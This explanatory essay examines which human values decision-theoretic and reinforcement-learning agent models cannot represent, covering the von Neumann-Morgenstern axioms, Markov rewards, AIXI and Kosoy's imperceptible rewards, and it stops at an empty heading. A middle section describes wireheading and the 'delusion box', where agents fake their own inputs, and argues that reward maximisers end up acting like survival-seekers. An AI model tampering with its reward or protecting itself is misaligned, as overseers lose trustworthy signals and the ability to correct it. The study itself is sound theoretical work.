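# Human values that formal agent frameworks cannot represent

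## What do formal models of an agent assume, and when do they fail to represent a value?

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that has aims and chooses accordingly. Economists use such models to study consumers and investors, philosophers use them to work out what rational choice requires, and computer scientists use them to design programs that learn by trial and error. The two dominant models come from decision theory and reinforcement learning. In decision theory, an agent ranks risky prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking that meets four conditions amounts to maximising the expected value of a single number. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

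The theorems of both models depend on structural assumptions about what an agent can want. Each assumption excludes something that many people care about, such as whether animals suffer where nobody will ever see them, or whether a good result came from breaking a promise, though most of the assumptions look harmless at first. How much an exclusion matters depends on what it means to "represent" a value and on what it would take to repair the model.

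### Ranking risky prospects

Suppose Nora has an old dog with a bad hip. An operation may cure him or kill him, and without it he will live on with a limp. Cure, limp and death are outcomes. A set of possible outcomes with a probability for each is a lottery, and Nora's preference relation is a ranking that says, for any two lotteries, which is at least as good. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B where each is at least as good as the other, and pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in this form:

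- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Nora may be indifferent, but she may not lack a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If Nora prefers the operation to the limp, she must still prefer it when a coin flip may first send the dog to some third treatment instead.
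- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some odds of cure against death are exactly as good, to Nora, as the certain limp.

A preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes: u(Σ pᵢhᵢ) = Σ pᵢu(hᵢ). Nora's case shows roughly how the proof works. Let u(cure) = 1 and u(death) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between cure and death is exactly as good as the limp. Suppose that for Nora it is a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of cure, so u(limp) = 0.7. By independence, she can replace the limp in any larger lottery with this gamble without making the lottery better or worse, until only cures and deaths remain. An operation with an 80 per cent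 chance of success is then worth 0.8 to her, more than the limp, so she should go ahead.

Utilities are fixed only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking unchanged, so a utility of 0.7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics to describe this. Utilities and rewards are syntax, and they get their meaning only from the preferences they represent. Whether a utility function can represent a value is therefore a question about rankings.

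Stochastic dominance is a weaker standard for comparing lotteries, and it needs no utilities. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and likelier for some level. Suppose one clinic offers an 80 per cent chance of cure, 10 of a limp and 10 of death, and a second offers 70, 15 and 15. The first is likelier to cure the dog (80 against 70) and likelier to leave him at least alive (90 against 85), so it dominates, and anyone who ranks cure above limp above death can see that it is better. Now suppose a third clinic offers 70, 25 and 5. It cures less often than the first but also kills less often, so neither dominates. Nora has to use her utilities to compare them, and the third clinic comes out slightly ahead, 0.875 to 0.87. Every expected-utility maximiser respects stochastic dominance, but an agent can respect dominance and still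 violate independence, so a theory of choice can drop that axiom without recommending anything plainly foolish.

### Acting and observing

The second model describes repeated choices, like Nora's each morning when she looks at the dog and then decides whether to walk him, rest him or give him a pill. A history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each history, and the environment gives the probability of each next observation. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every history, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over histories, which links this model to the first.

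Reward is a number that the agent receives at each time step. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each step is a day and γ = 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward today. If no daily reward exceeds 1, no life can be worth more than 10, however long it is. This ceiling is an assumption about value, even though modellers usually adopt discounting as a convenient way to keep the sum finite.

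A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Without that restriction, utilities are easy to convert into rewards. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history without it), so the rewards add up to the total change in utility. But computing this reward may require remembering the entire history. A Markov reward exists only for preferences that also satisfy a fifth axiom, about time.

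A history contains only what Nora has observed and done. If the dog hides his pain and no later sign reveals it, the pain appears in no history, so the model represents two worlds that differ only in that pain as the same world. This is also true of the model's most ambitious version.

That version is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an idealised agent for unknown environments. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formulate it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the agent starts from a mixture of, roughly, all environments that a computer program could generate. Each environment ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. As observations come in, environments that predicted them badly lose weight, and at each step AIXI takes the action that maximises expected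 discounted reward under the updated mixture. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes both AIXI and its starting weights as incomputable, so no computer can run it. No other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but with an unlucky choice of starting weights AIXI may never come to act optimally in its actual environment, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the theory as a reference point in *From AGI to ASI*, placing "Universal AI" at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

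### Three ways of failing to represent a value

The plainest failure occurs when no function of the permitted kind gives the right ranking. Suppose the dog's good and bad days alternate whatever Nora does, and on each kind of day she can walk him or rest him, which makes four policies. Suppose also that Nora values routine, so she ranks walking him every day and resting him every day above either mixture. A Markov reward depends only on the kind of day and what she does, so the worth of a policy is the sum of a part for good days and a part for bad days. Always walking beats resting on good days and walking on bad ones, so walking must be the better choice for good days. But always resting beats walking on good days and resting on bad ones, so resting must also be the better choice for good days. These conclusions contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses Nora's liking for routine.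 *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. The obvious repair in Nora's case is to include what she did the day before in the description of each day, and to reward repetition.

In other cases a utility function exists, but no policy is best. Suppose the dog grows stronger while he waits, so that an operation in week t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 in week two, 0.9 in week ten and 0.99 in week a hundred. Nora is in no hurry, and never operating is worth nothing. Whatever week she picks, the next is better, but if she always waits for the next week she never operates. The example adapts one by Wyeth and Hutter, who extend AIXI from rewards to utility functions over whole histories and find that they need an extra condition: histories that agree for long enough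 at the start must have nearly equal utility. (They call this continuity, but it is a different condition from the axiom of that name.) Nora's utility function violates it, because waiting a million weeks and then operating successfully gives the same history for those million weeks as never operating, yet is worth much more. If she discounts recovery by 5 per cent for each week of delay, the fifth week is best, but she may not believe that a later recovery is worth less.

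The third kind of failure concerns learning. Suppose Nora has two unlabelled tonics for the dog. A daily dose of one has a small chance p of curing him permanently, and a daily dose of the other has the same chance of paralysing him permanently. She wants him never to be paralysed. That goal ranks her policies, and the best is to give the good tonic every day, but she does not know which tonic that is. If p is one in ten thousand, a thousand trial doses have less than a 10 per cent chance of showing any effect, and for any number of trials there is some p small enough to make them almost uninformative. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), which has a case with the same structure, proves a general result for goals stated in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An algorithm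 can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, with high probability and after finitely many trials, only if some fixed number of steps settles whether the goal has succeeded. "Never" and "eventually" goals do not meet this condition. Discounting would restore the guarantee, because a very rare paralysis would probably lie so far in the future that choosing the wrong tonic would barely lower a policy's value. But it would also make Nora care less about the paralysis she wanted to prevent.

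### The best policy or the whole ranking?

Whether Markov rewards are expressive enough depends on what they are used for. If the aim is only to make a given policy optimal, they suffice for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The reward can be 0 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note this construction and call this version of the problem "rather trivial". The construction works regardless of what the agent values, so it gives no information about those values.

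The more demanding standard requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Most rankings then have no Markov reward that produces them. In Nora's alternating world, the four policies have 24 possible strict rankings, and Markov rewards can produce 8 of them. With three kinds of day in rotation, there are eight policies and 40,320 rankings, and Markov rewards can produce 96 of them, or one in 420. Abel and colleagues found a similar but less dramatic limit in experiments on a related standard. They drew 200 random sets of "acceptable" policies for each setting in small artificial worlds and asked whether some Markov reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward.

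Skalse and Abate argue for the demanding standard on practical grounds. No one finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that a learner may reach. Abel and colleagues make a related point with a small grid containing a goal and a fire. A task that specifies only the best route to the goal leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The case seems stronger still for human values, because much of what people value shows in how they compare second-best and terrible options. A model that got only the ideal right would miss most of what they value.

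### What a repair can cost

A patch is a change to a formal model that lets it represent a value it had excluded. Patches are easy to find, but they can make the theory empty by letting it fit any behaviour, remove learning guarantees, leave the agent with no best policy, make the agent exploitable, or require extra memory or computation. Nora's tonics and her endlessly postponed operation illustrate the loss of learning guarantees and the lack of a best policy.

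Someone can defend an axiom by redescription, which means building the troublesome value into the description of the outcomes so that the axiom is no longer violated, but this risks making the axiom empty. Suppose Nora would choose the operation over the limp, the limp over a trial drug, and the trial drug over the operation. Her preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. A defender of the axiom can answer that "the operation, when the alternative was a limp" and "the operation, when the alternative was the drug" are two different outcomes. Described that way, her three choices have no outcome in common, so they no longer form a circle. Sometimes this is right, because turning down a safe option changes what Nora would have to live with afterwards. But if any difference at all may count, every possible set of choices satisfies the axioms. The same problem arises when utilities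 are assigned to whole histories. If every history in which a stone lies still has utility 1 and all others have 0, the stone is a perfect maximiser. Redescription avoids this emptiness only if there is some limit on which differences may count, for instance only those that the person can point to and say she cares about.

If Nora keeps her circular preferences instead, she can be exploited by a money pump. She holds the trial drug and would pay a pound to exchange it for the limp, another to exchange the limp for the operation, and a third to exchange the operation for the trial drug. She would then have the trial drug again and be three pounds poorer. She can avoid this by foreseeing the whole series of exchanges and refusing the first, so how exploitable she is depends on how far ahead she looks.

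Perhaps the most common drawback of more expressive objectives is that they need more memory and computation. A reward that depends on the whole history has to tell histories apart, and with three possible observations and two actions each day, there are more than three quadrillion possible histories of twenty days. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and determined, for every pair, whether one could express all the rankings of policies that the other could. One highly expressive option combines many separate rewards, but to express all it can, it needs one for every triple of state, action and next state, which comes to 48 in a world of four states and three actions. The most expressive option lists the ranking of policies directly, so it can express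 any ranking. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

### Values and mistakes

A model that fails to reproduce somebody's choices has not necessarily excluded a value, because people also make mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, perhaps because he wants anchovies, or perhaps because he wants tuna and has misread the can. It also describes a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it hardly affects health. A theory of human values does not need to represent preferences that come from such errors. Excluding a value counts against a model only if the person would still endorse that value after learning the facts and seeing which axiom the choice violates.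 If Nora's circular preferences disappear once she compares the vet's bills properly, the transitivity axiom has helped her correct a mistake. But if she understands the argument and still says that routine matters, the Markov reward has failed to represent something she values.

People can also have values that their behaviour never shows. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to act on that value. Even a complete utility function would leave out why a person values what she does. If it assigns one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, it does not record that she values the first for the sake of the second. This omission may make no difference to her choices while the world stays as it is, but it does once flu disappears.

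Some values are excluded directly by a framework's axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness excludes virtues that resist comparison, such as happiness and justice, and that independence conflicts with risk-sensitive aims. Other exclusions come from how a framework models the agent's interaction with its environment, or from more specialised theories. One such theory is infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's account of an agent whose values concern which computations the universe runs. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make the world worse.

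| Assumption | A value it excludes |
|---|---|
| Goals concern only what the agent observes | That no animal suffers where nobody will ever see it |
| The agent's model of the world keeps the same basic objects | Loyalty to a friend, whatever people turn out to consist of |
| Monotonicity principle | That a certain kind of torment should not exist at all |
| More of a good thing is never worse | Moderation, where one addition too many spoils the whole |
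| Independence | Giving two people with equal claims an equal chance |
| Value has an upper limit | That each further life saved matters as much as the first, however many there are |
| Completeness | That some virtues, such as happiness and justice, cannot be ranked against each other |
| Transitivity | Judging each pair of options by whatever matters most between those two |
| Continuity | A prohibition that no lesser good can outweigh, at any odds |
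| Plans stay consistent over time | Leaving one's later self free to take up new ends |
| Reward depends only on the latest step | That a good result came about without a broken promise |
| Reward depends only on what actually happens | Always being able to turn back, even if one never does |

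## Can an agent that judges by its observations care about suffering it never sees?

People often spend money on strangers whose fate they will never learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If her donation prevents a child there from catching malaria, nothing in Alice's life will show it. She may also enjoy the feeling of having helped, but if that feeling were all she wanted, a fraudulent charity that sent convincing thank-you letters would serve her just as well, and few donors would accept that.

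Formally, Alice has an imperceptible reward, one that depends on facts she does not observe when they occur. The healthy child never appears in any of Alice's histories, so reinforcement learning seems to exclude what she cares about. Whether it does depends on whether Alice only has to plan with her existing beliefs or also has to learn which of her actions help.

### Who would enter the experience machine?

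The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the standard thought experiment about values of this kind. He imagined a machine that gives its user any experiences she likes, such as writing a great book or making a friend. The 1974 version offers two years at a time. In the 1989 version the user enters for life and forgets having done so, and friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines for everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that contact with reality matters to them apart from how their lives feel. His target was the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well, but the argument applies equally to an agent that values only its observations. Such an agent has to rate a real life and a simulated one as equals when they contain the same observations.

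Most people do refuse, but researchers disagree about why. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested the 1974 version, and 84 per cent of 79 participants declined to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who declined gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction. People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. In one, the student's real self was in a maximum-security prison; in another, he was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco; and the third didn't describe his real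 life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality. That figure appears to come from the prison version alone, in which reality had little to offer, so it is weaker evidence of a bias towards one's current life than it seems.

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead. He described a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. He then asked which life Boris should choose. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 participants chose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point rise to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for someone else and 12 to the time Boris had already spent in a machine. On those figures, attachment to the status quo accounts for less than a third of the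 rise.

The same slides contain a newer survey that separates people's attachment to reality from their attachment to the people in it. Weijers offered 140 American participants a permanent place in a machine and asked what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 participants that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were permanently out of reach. In that group, 68 per cent said they should accept. Other people seem to be a large part of why people stay in reality. Hindriks and Douven found a similar shift when they replaced the machine with a pill that makes its user feel wonderful but leaves her perception of the world intact. The share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

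These studies set aside some of the answers that bear most directly on unseen suffering. One philosopher in a survey by Löhr refused the machine, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such replies as failures to accept the thought experiment's terms, since Nozick stipulates that nobody outside needs help. Excluding them is fair in a study of what makes one's own life go well. But this philosopher still cared about what happened to her real husband and son, even though the machine would have given her perfect copies of them.

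*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, a study by Arrieta Zefferino and the economist Lukas Bolte, does not involve machines. Participants chose on behalf of other people whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42 per cent judged the person's welfare only by what was true, 22 per cent only by what the person believed, and 29 per cent by both. So about seven in ten gave some weight to facts that the person would never know. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, remains unpersuaded and points to users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But these users meet real people there, so the example is not evidence against caring about others. The surveys do not settle how much people value reality as such, but they give no reason to dismiss Alice's concern for the child as a mistake.

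### Why AIXI would choose the illusion

AIXI would have no reason to refuse Nozick's experience machine. In the standard version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, each percept from the environment consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The reward that AIXI maximises is therefore part of its input.

Suppose a farmer rewards AIXI for keeping her animals free of pain. In the notation of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the farmer looks at the state s of the farm and gives an inner reward ř = u(s), but the agent receives r = d(ř), where d represents any interference with the signal on the way. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, then r = 1 whatever the animals feel. "Wireheading" is the usual name for this kind of self-deception.

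Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out when agents modelled on AIXI would deceive themselves in this way. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Each action then consists of something the agent does in the world and a small program that converts the world's true output into what the agent observes. At the start, the program leaves that output unchanged.

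Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let r̄, which is below 1, be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect more than P per step. Ignoring the box gives it an expected reward of at most r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, or at most P·r̄ + (1 − P) overall. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds for r̄ = 0.5 and about 91 per cent for r̄ = 0.9. Higher expected rewards on the farm raise the threshold, but it always stays below 1. The agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see every animal in pain on the farm while receiving the maximum reward.

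Replacing rewards with a goal, such as "see to it that the animals are well", does not avoid this problem. Ring and Orseau considered such an agent, but they had to state its goal in terms of observations, and it also uses the box. The agent prefers to succeed early. If faked observations would satisfy the goal in three steps and real work would take ten, it chooses the fake as soon as it gives the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. But that agent seeks information about the farm, and cares no more about the animals than the other agents do.

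Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. Neither detail affects the central point, which is that an agent that maximises a number it receives has no reason to care where the number comes from.

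### Scoring histories by what they say about the child

All the agents that fall for the box score only their inputs. A history also contains the agent's own actions, and this makes another kind of score possible. Let R(s) be the hidden reward, which depends on the true state s of the world. Kosoy replaces it with its expected value given the history h so far:

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Suppose Alice's hidden reward for each month is 1 if a certain child is free of malaria and 0 if not. She believes the child has a 95 per cent chance of being free of malaria if she donates and 85 per cent if she does not, so her expected reward is 0.95 for a month in which she donates and 0.85 for a month in which she does not. Both numbers depend only on her history, so the formal framework can represent them.

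If Alice averages ER(h) over all the histories a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities, she gets the expected value of the hidden reward R(s). This holds for every policy and at every step, so it also holds for the discounted sum. The perceived score therefore ranks her policies exactly as the hidden reward would, so a planner with the right beliefs can act for people it will never see.

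It can also resist the delusion box. Suppose Alice could program a screen to show her a healthy child every morning. She would know she had done so, because her history includes her own actions. The picture would appear whether the child was ill or well, so it would leave her estimate at 0.85, and she would do better to donate. Nozick's machine makes its user forget that she entered, whereas the history in the formal model records every action. But even a person who will forget can work out beforehand what entering would do to her family. The illusion attracts AIXI because its reward is part of the percept, and a score that uses the whole history need not have this flaw.

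The score, however, mixes what Alice values with what she believes. Suppose her brother Ben cares about the child exactly as much as she does but thinks that mosquito nets are useless. He would give a month with a donation 0.85, where she would give it 0.95. Their utility functions over histories therefore differ, although they disagree only about nets. Kosoy adds that the score is more complicated than the original reward, because an agent computing ER has to work out what each history implies about the hidden state, and that a general-purpose learning algorithm may therefore need much more computation to handle it.

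### Two worlds that look the same

The more serious problem arises when Alice has to learn. Theorists judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Expected utility evaluates a policy using the agent's own beliefs, so a badly misinformed agent can rate a poor plan highly. A guarantee of low regret means the agent will eventually do nearly as well as an informed one.

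Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value changes the regret because it also changes the informed agent. That agent still knows how its actions affect its observations, but it has to calculate its reward with the formula for ER, as if it did not know which environment it was in.

Kosoy's Example 1 shows how large the difference can be. There are three states, s₀, s₋ and s₊, with rewards of ½, 0 and 1. The agent starts in s₀ and has two actions, a₋ and a₊. It always makes the same observation, whatever it does. It knows that one of two hypotheses is true:

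| | Action a₊ leads to | Action a₋ leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis T₊ | s₊, reward 1 | s₋, reward 0 |
| Hypothesis T₋ | s₋, reward 0 | s₊, reward 1 |

Alice would be in this position if she had to donate each month to one of two funds, one that protected the child and one that endangered him, and nothing she could ever see depended on which was which. No mistake would be irreversible, because the next state would depend only on her latest choice. But however many months she donated, she could never find out whether she had made a mistake.

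Suppose Alice thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Then every policy has an expected reward of ½ each month, for a total of ½ · 1/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ. An informed agent gets ½ in the first month and 1 in each later month, for a total of ½ + γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the totals are 5 and 9.5, so Alice's regret is 4.5. After the replacement, the score is ½ in every history. Every policy is then optimal and the informed agent also gets 5, so Alice's regret is zero. By this measure she has nothing left to learn, even though she may be harming the child every month.

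If rewards are scaled so that 1 every month totals 1, Alice's regret is γ/2, which rises towards one half as she gives more weight to the future. In a problem that an agent can learn, regret would shrink towards zero instead. Alice would do better with better initial beliefs. If she gave T₊ a probability of 90 per cent, she would always choose a₊ and could expect a reward of 0.9 in every month after the first. But that confidence could not come from experience, and experience could never correct it.

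### Rewards that an experiment could measure

Kosoy attributes the trouble with Example 1 to the reward being unobservable as well as imperceptible. No experiment could distinguish s₊ from s₋, which differ only in the labels and numbers the model gives them. Kosoy compares caring about the difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence or condition makes no difference to anything. The child in Africa is different because somebody could go and examine him. Kosoy's patch therefore attaches rewards to states that differ in what they would lead an agent to observe.

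An instrumental state specifies the probability of each observation after each action the agent might take, then does the same for the next action given that first action and observation, and so on without end. Two descriptions of the world give the same instrumental state exactly when no policy could produce different observation statistics under them.

The simplest case has one step. Suppose Nora's old dog is hiding his pain. She can press his hip or throw him a ball, and he will either yelp or keep quiet. His one-step instrumental state is a pair of numbers (x, y), where x is the chance that he yelps if she presses and y is the chance that he yelps if she throws. The possible states form a square. A healthy dog might be at (0.1, 0.1) and a sore one at (0.9, 0.3). Even if Nora does neither and sees nothing, the two dogs are in different states. A reward can now be a function of the dog's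 state, so it can be low while he lies silently in pain.

Kosoy requires the reward function R to be continuous and affine. Continuous means that two states that would look nearly the same through a long enough series of observations have nearly the same reward. Affine means that R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν) for any states μ and ν and any probability p. R must be affine because a mixture of two states produces the same statistics as a lottery between them. If an agent values lotteries by their expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it must value the mixture the same way. Otherwise, its reward would depend on a difference that no experiment could detect.

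Requiring the reward to be affine rules out some values, as the square shows. A coin flip between a dog that would yelp at both tests and one that would yelp at neither gives the state (½, ½). So does a coin flip between a dog that would yelp only when pressed and one that would yelp only at the throw. An affine reward must therefore satisfy R(1,1) + R(0,0) = R(1,0) + R(0,1). This means Nora cannot treat a dog that would fail both tests as worse than the two failures added together. She could if she were able to perform both tests in turn without the first affecting the second, because the longer instrumental state would then record how the results were correlated. The affine condition excludes only values about combinations that no possible series of actions would reveal.

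Under these conditions, Kosoy proves a theorem about experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The expected score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which the experiment began. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward there is an experiment whose expected score equals that reward, which makes the score an unbiased estimate of it.

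For Nora, suppose R(x, y) = 1 − 0.75x − 0.25y, so that pain under pressure counts three times as much as pain at play. She can press the dog's hip with probability 0.75 or throw the ball with probability 0.25, then score 1 if he keeps quiet and 0 if he yelps. The expected score is 0.75(1 − x) + 0.25(1 − y), which equals R. A single trial gives only a 0 or a 1, but the average over many trials comes close to R. Kosoy's proof generalises this method by choosing each test with a probability proportional to how much the reward varies with the result. Kosoy approximates rewards that depend on the endless future by rewards that depend on finitely many steps, and picks the length of the experiment at random so that long ones are rare.

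The agent does not have to run the experiment all the time, and often it should not. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside that control mechanical arms, which can bend scrap metal inside. Mice in the box cause damage, and sounds from it hint at what is happening. Clippy can also open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the arms thrash and ruin whatever they have made. A sensible Clippy opens the shutter now and then to learn which sequences of levers work, and afterwards keeps it closed. It then has paperclips for most of its life but hardly ever sees one. An agent that valued the sight of paperclips would keep opening the shutter and destroy them.

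Alice's case has the same structure if she can occasionally pay for a survey of the villages that receive nets. Measuring what nets achieve may also harm the people she wants to help, because some villages may have to go without nets for a while, much as Clippy has to ruin some paperclips. If the reward refers to the state at the start of the experiment, the agent can count this harm as a loss and stop measuring once it knows enough.

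Kosoy also restores a guarantee on regret, in a simplified setting where the agent sees the full state but does not know its significance. For example, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which ball is which, but does not know whether gold or silver is heavier until it weighs some. If no action is a trap and the experiments have a bounded expected length, regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, so the agent can learn to serve a value it does not perceive. With rewards scaled so that receiving 1 at every step counts as 1 in total, regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant times the cube root of (1 − γ)·ln(1/(1 − γ)). For rewards that the agent perceives directly, the corresponding bound uses the square root of the same quantity. When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the cube root falls from 0.36 to 0.10 and the square root from 0.21 to 0.03, so the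 guarantee improves more slowly for rewards the agent does not perceive.

### Suffering beyond every test

The patch treats states as the same if they lead to the same observations. In Example 1, the states s₀, s₋ and s₊ all lead to the same endless series of identical observations, so they are one instrumental state and must have one reward. This removes the problem because Alice is no longer allowed to care which fund protects the child.

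Whether this is a loss depends on what lies beyond the tests. The agent gives up nothing if it is a Flying Spaghetti Monster, but there can also be real suffering that the agent can't detect with its own actions and sensors. Suppose somebody sends a spacecraft with animals on board permanently out of radio contact, and can choose before the launch whether to stock it with food. Once contact has ended, she can't observe any difference between a ship of starving animals and a ship of contented ones. The two ships have the same instrumental state, so an instrumental reward assigns them equal value from then on. Hardly anyone would agree that they are equally good, because people expect animals without food to starve even when nobody can observe it.

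That knowledge comes from animals that somebody has been able to watch, and it applies to the spacecraft on the assumption that the same simple laws hold everywhere. A planner can use it by assigning ER(h) to histories in which the food was or was not on board. Kosoy allows for something like this with "semi-instrumental" rewards, which may depend on the history so far as well as on the current instrumental state. Without further restrictions, however, any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, so these rewards cannot separate intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour. Kosoy gives this as the reason for studying the narrower class.

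If a creature's behaviour and physiology would be exactly the same whether or not it felt anything, no experiment could settle whether it did, and an instrumental reward could not depend on the answer. Such a reward therefore cannot represent the concern of someone who thinks that feeling might be present or absent when all measurements are identical, though this is not a problem for someone who thinks that pain always makes some measurable difference. Infra-Bayesian physicalism attaches value to computations instead of possible observations.

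### Dying for somebody else

Everyone's observations end at death, but many people care about what happens afterwards. They make wills, plant slow-growing trees and occasionally give their lives for others. Kosoy discusses a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. If assassins open fire and the robot can stop the bullets only with its body, doing so may be its best option, even though it will never learn whether the person survived.

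Self-sacrifice is hard to represent with instrumental rewards, because they are defined over an endless series of actions and observations. The simplest way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies, and only then. All futures in which the agent is dead then become one instrumental state with one fixed reward, c. Suppose a robot can die shielding its client from assassins, and that while the robot is alive, each step has a reward of 1 if the client is alive and 0 if not. If the robot stands aside, the client dies and every later step is worth 0. If it steps in, every later step is worth c, whether the client escapes or the assassins fire again. No value of c makes the robot's choice depend on whether the sacrifice works. If c is above 0, the robot will sacrifice itself even when this is useless, and if c is below 0, it will refuse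 even when doing so would save the client.

Kosoy considers several ways out. One is to treat the dead agent as a ghost that keeps observing the world but can no longer affect it, so the client's survival would affect what the ghost observes. An agent that gives more weight to simpler environments might even come to believe in such an afterlife, if the simplest way to extend its camera's video is to let the video continue after the agent is shut down. Kosoy calls this construct very fragile. Another option is to allow many dead states with different rewards but identical observations. The robot can then value the right thing, but this brings back the unobservable rewards of Example 1 and gives up all guarantees about learning.

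The proposal Kosoy finds most promising uses delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand a decision to an adviser who knows about dangers the agent cannot safely explore. The reward for living states would have to be instrumental, but the reward for dead states could be anything, because the adviser would supply the missing information. Kosoy thinks a bound on regret is plausible under these conditions and leaves the proof to future work. The idea also suggests an account of human self-sacrifice. A person who dies for her family cannot have learned from experience that this was worth doing, and may be relying on what the people around her have taught her. On this account, individuals can sacrifice themselves intelligibly, but humanity as a whole cannot, because nobody would be left to advise it. Kosoy finds this restriction intuitive, though someone who would want humanity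 to sacrifice itself for another species if necessary might not.

Ring and Orseau also considered a reinforcement learner, an agent that values its own inputs, with a delusion box and a program it can lose. The box lets it give itself the maximum reward at any time, so all it has left to protect is the program that collects the reward. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive.

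### Utilities over whole histories

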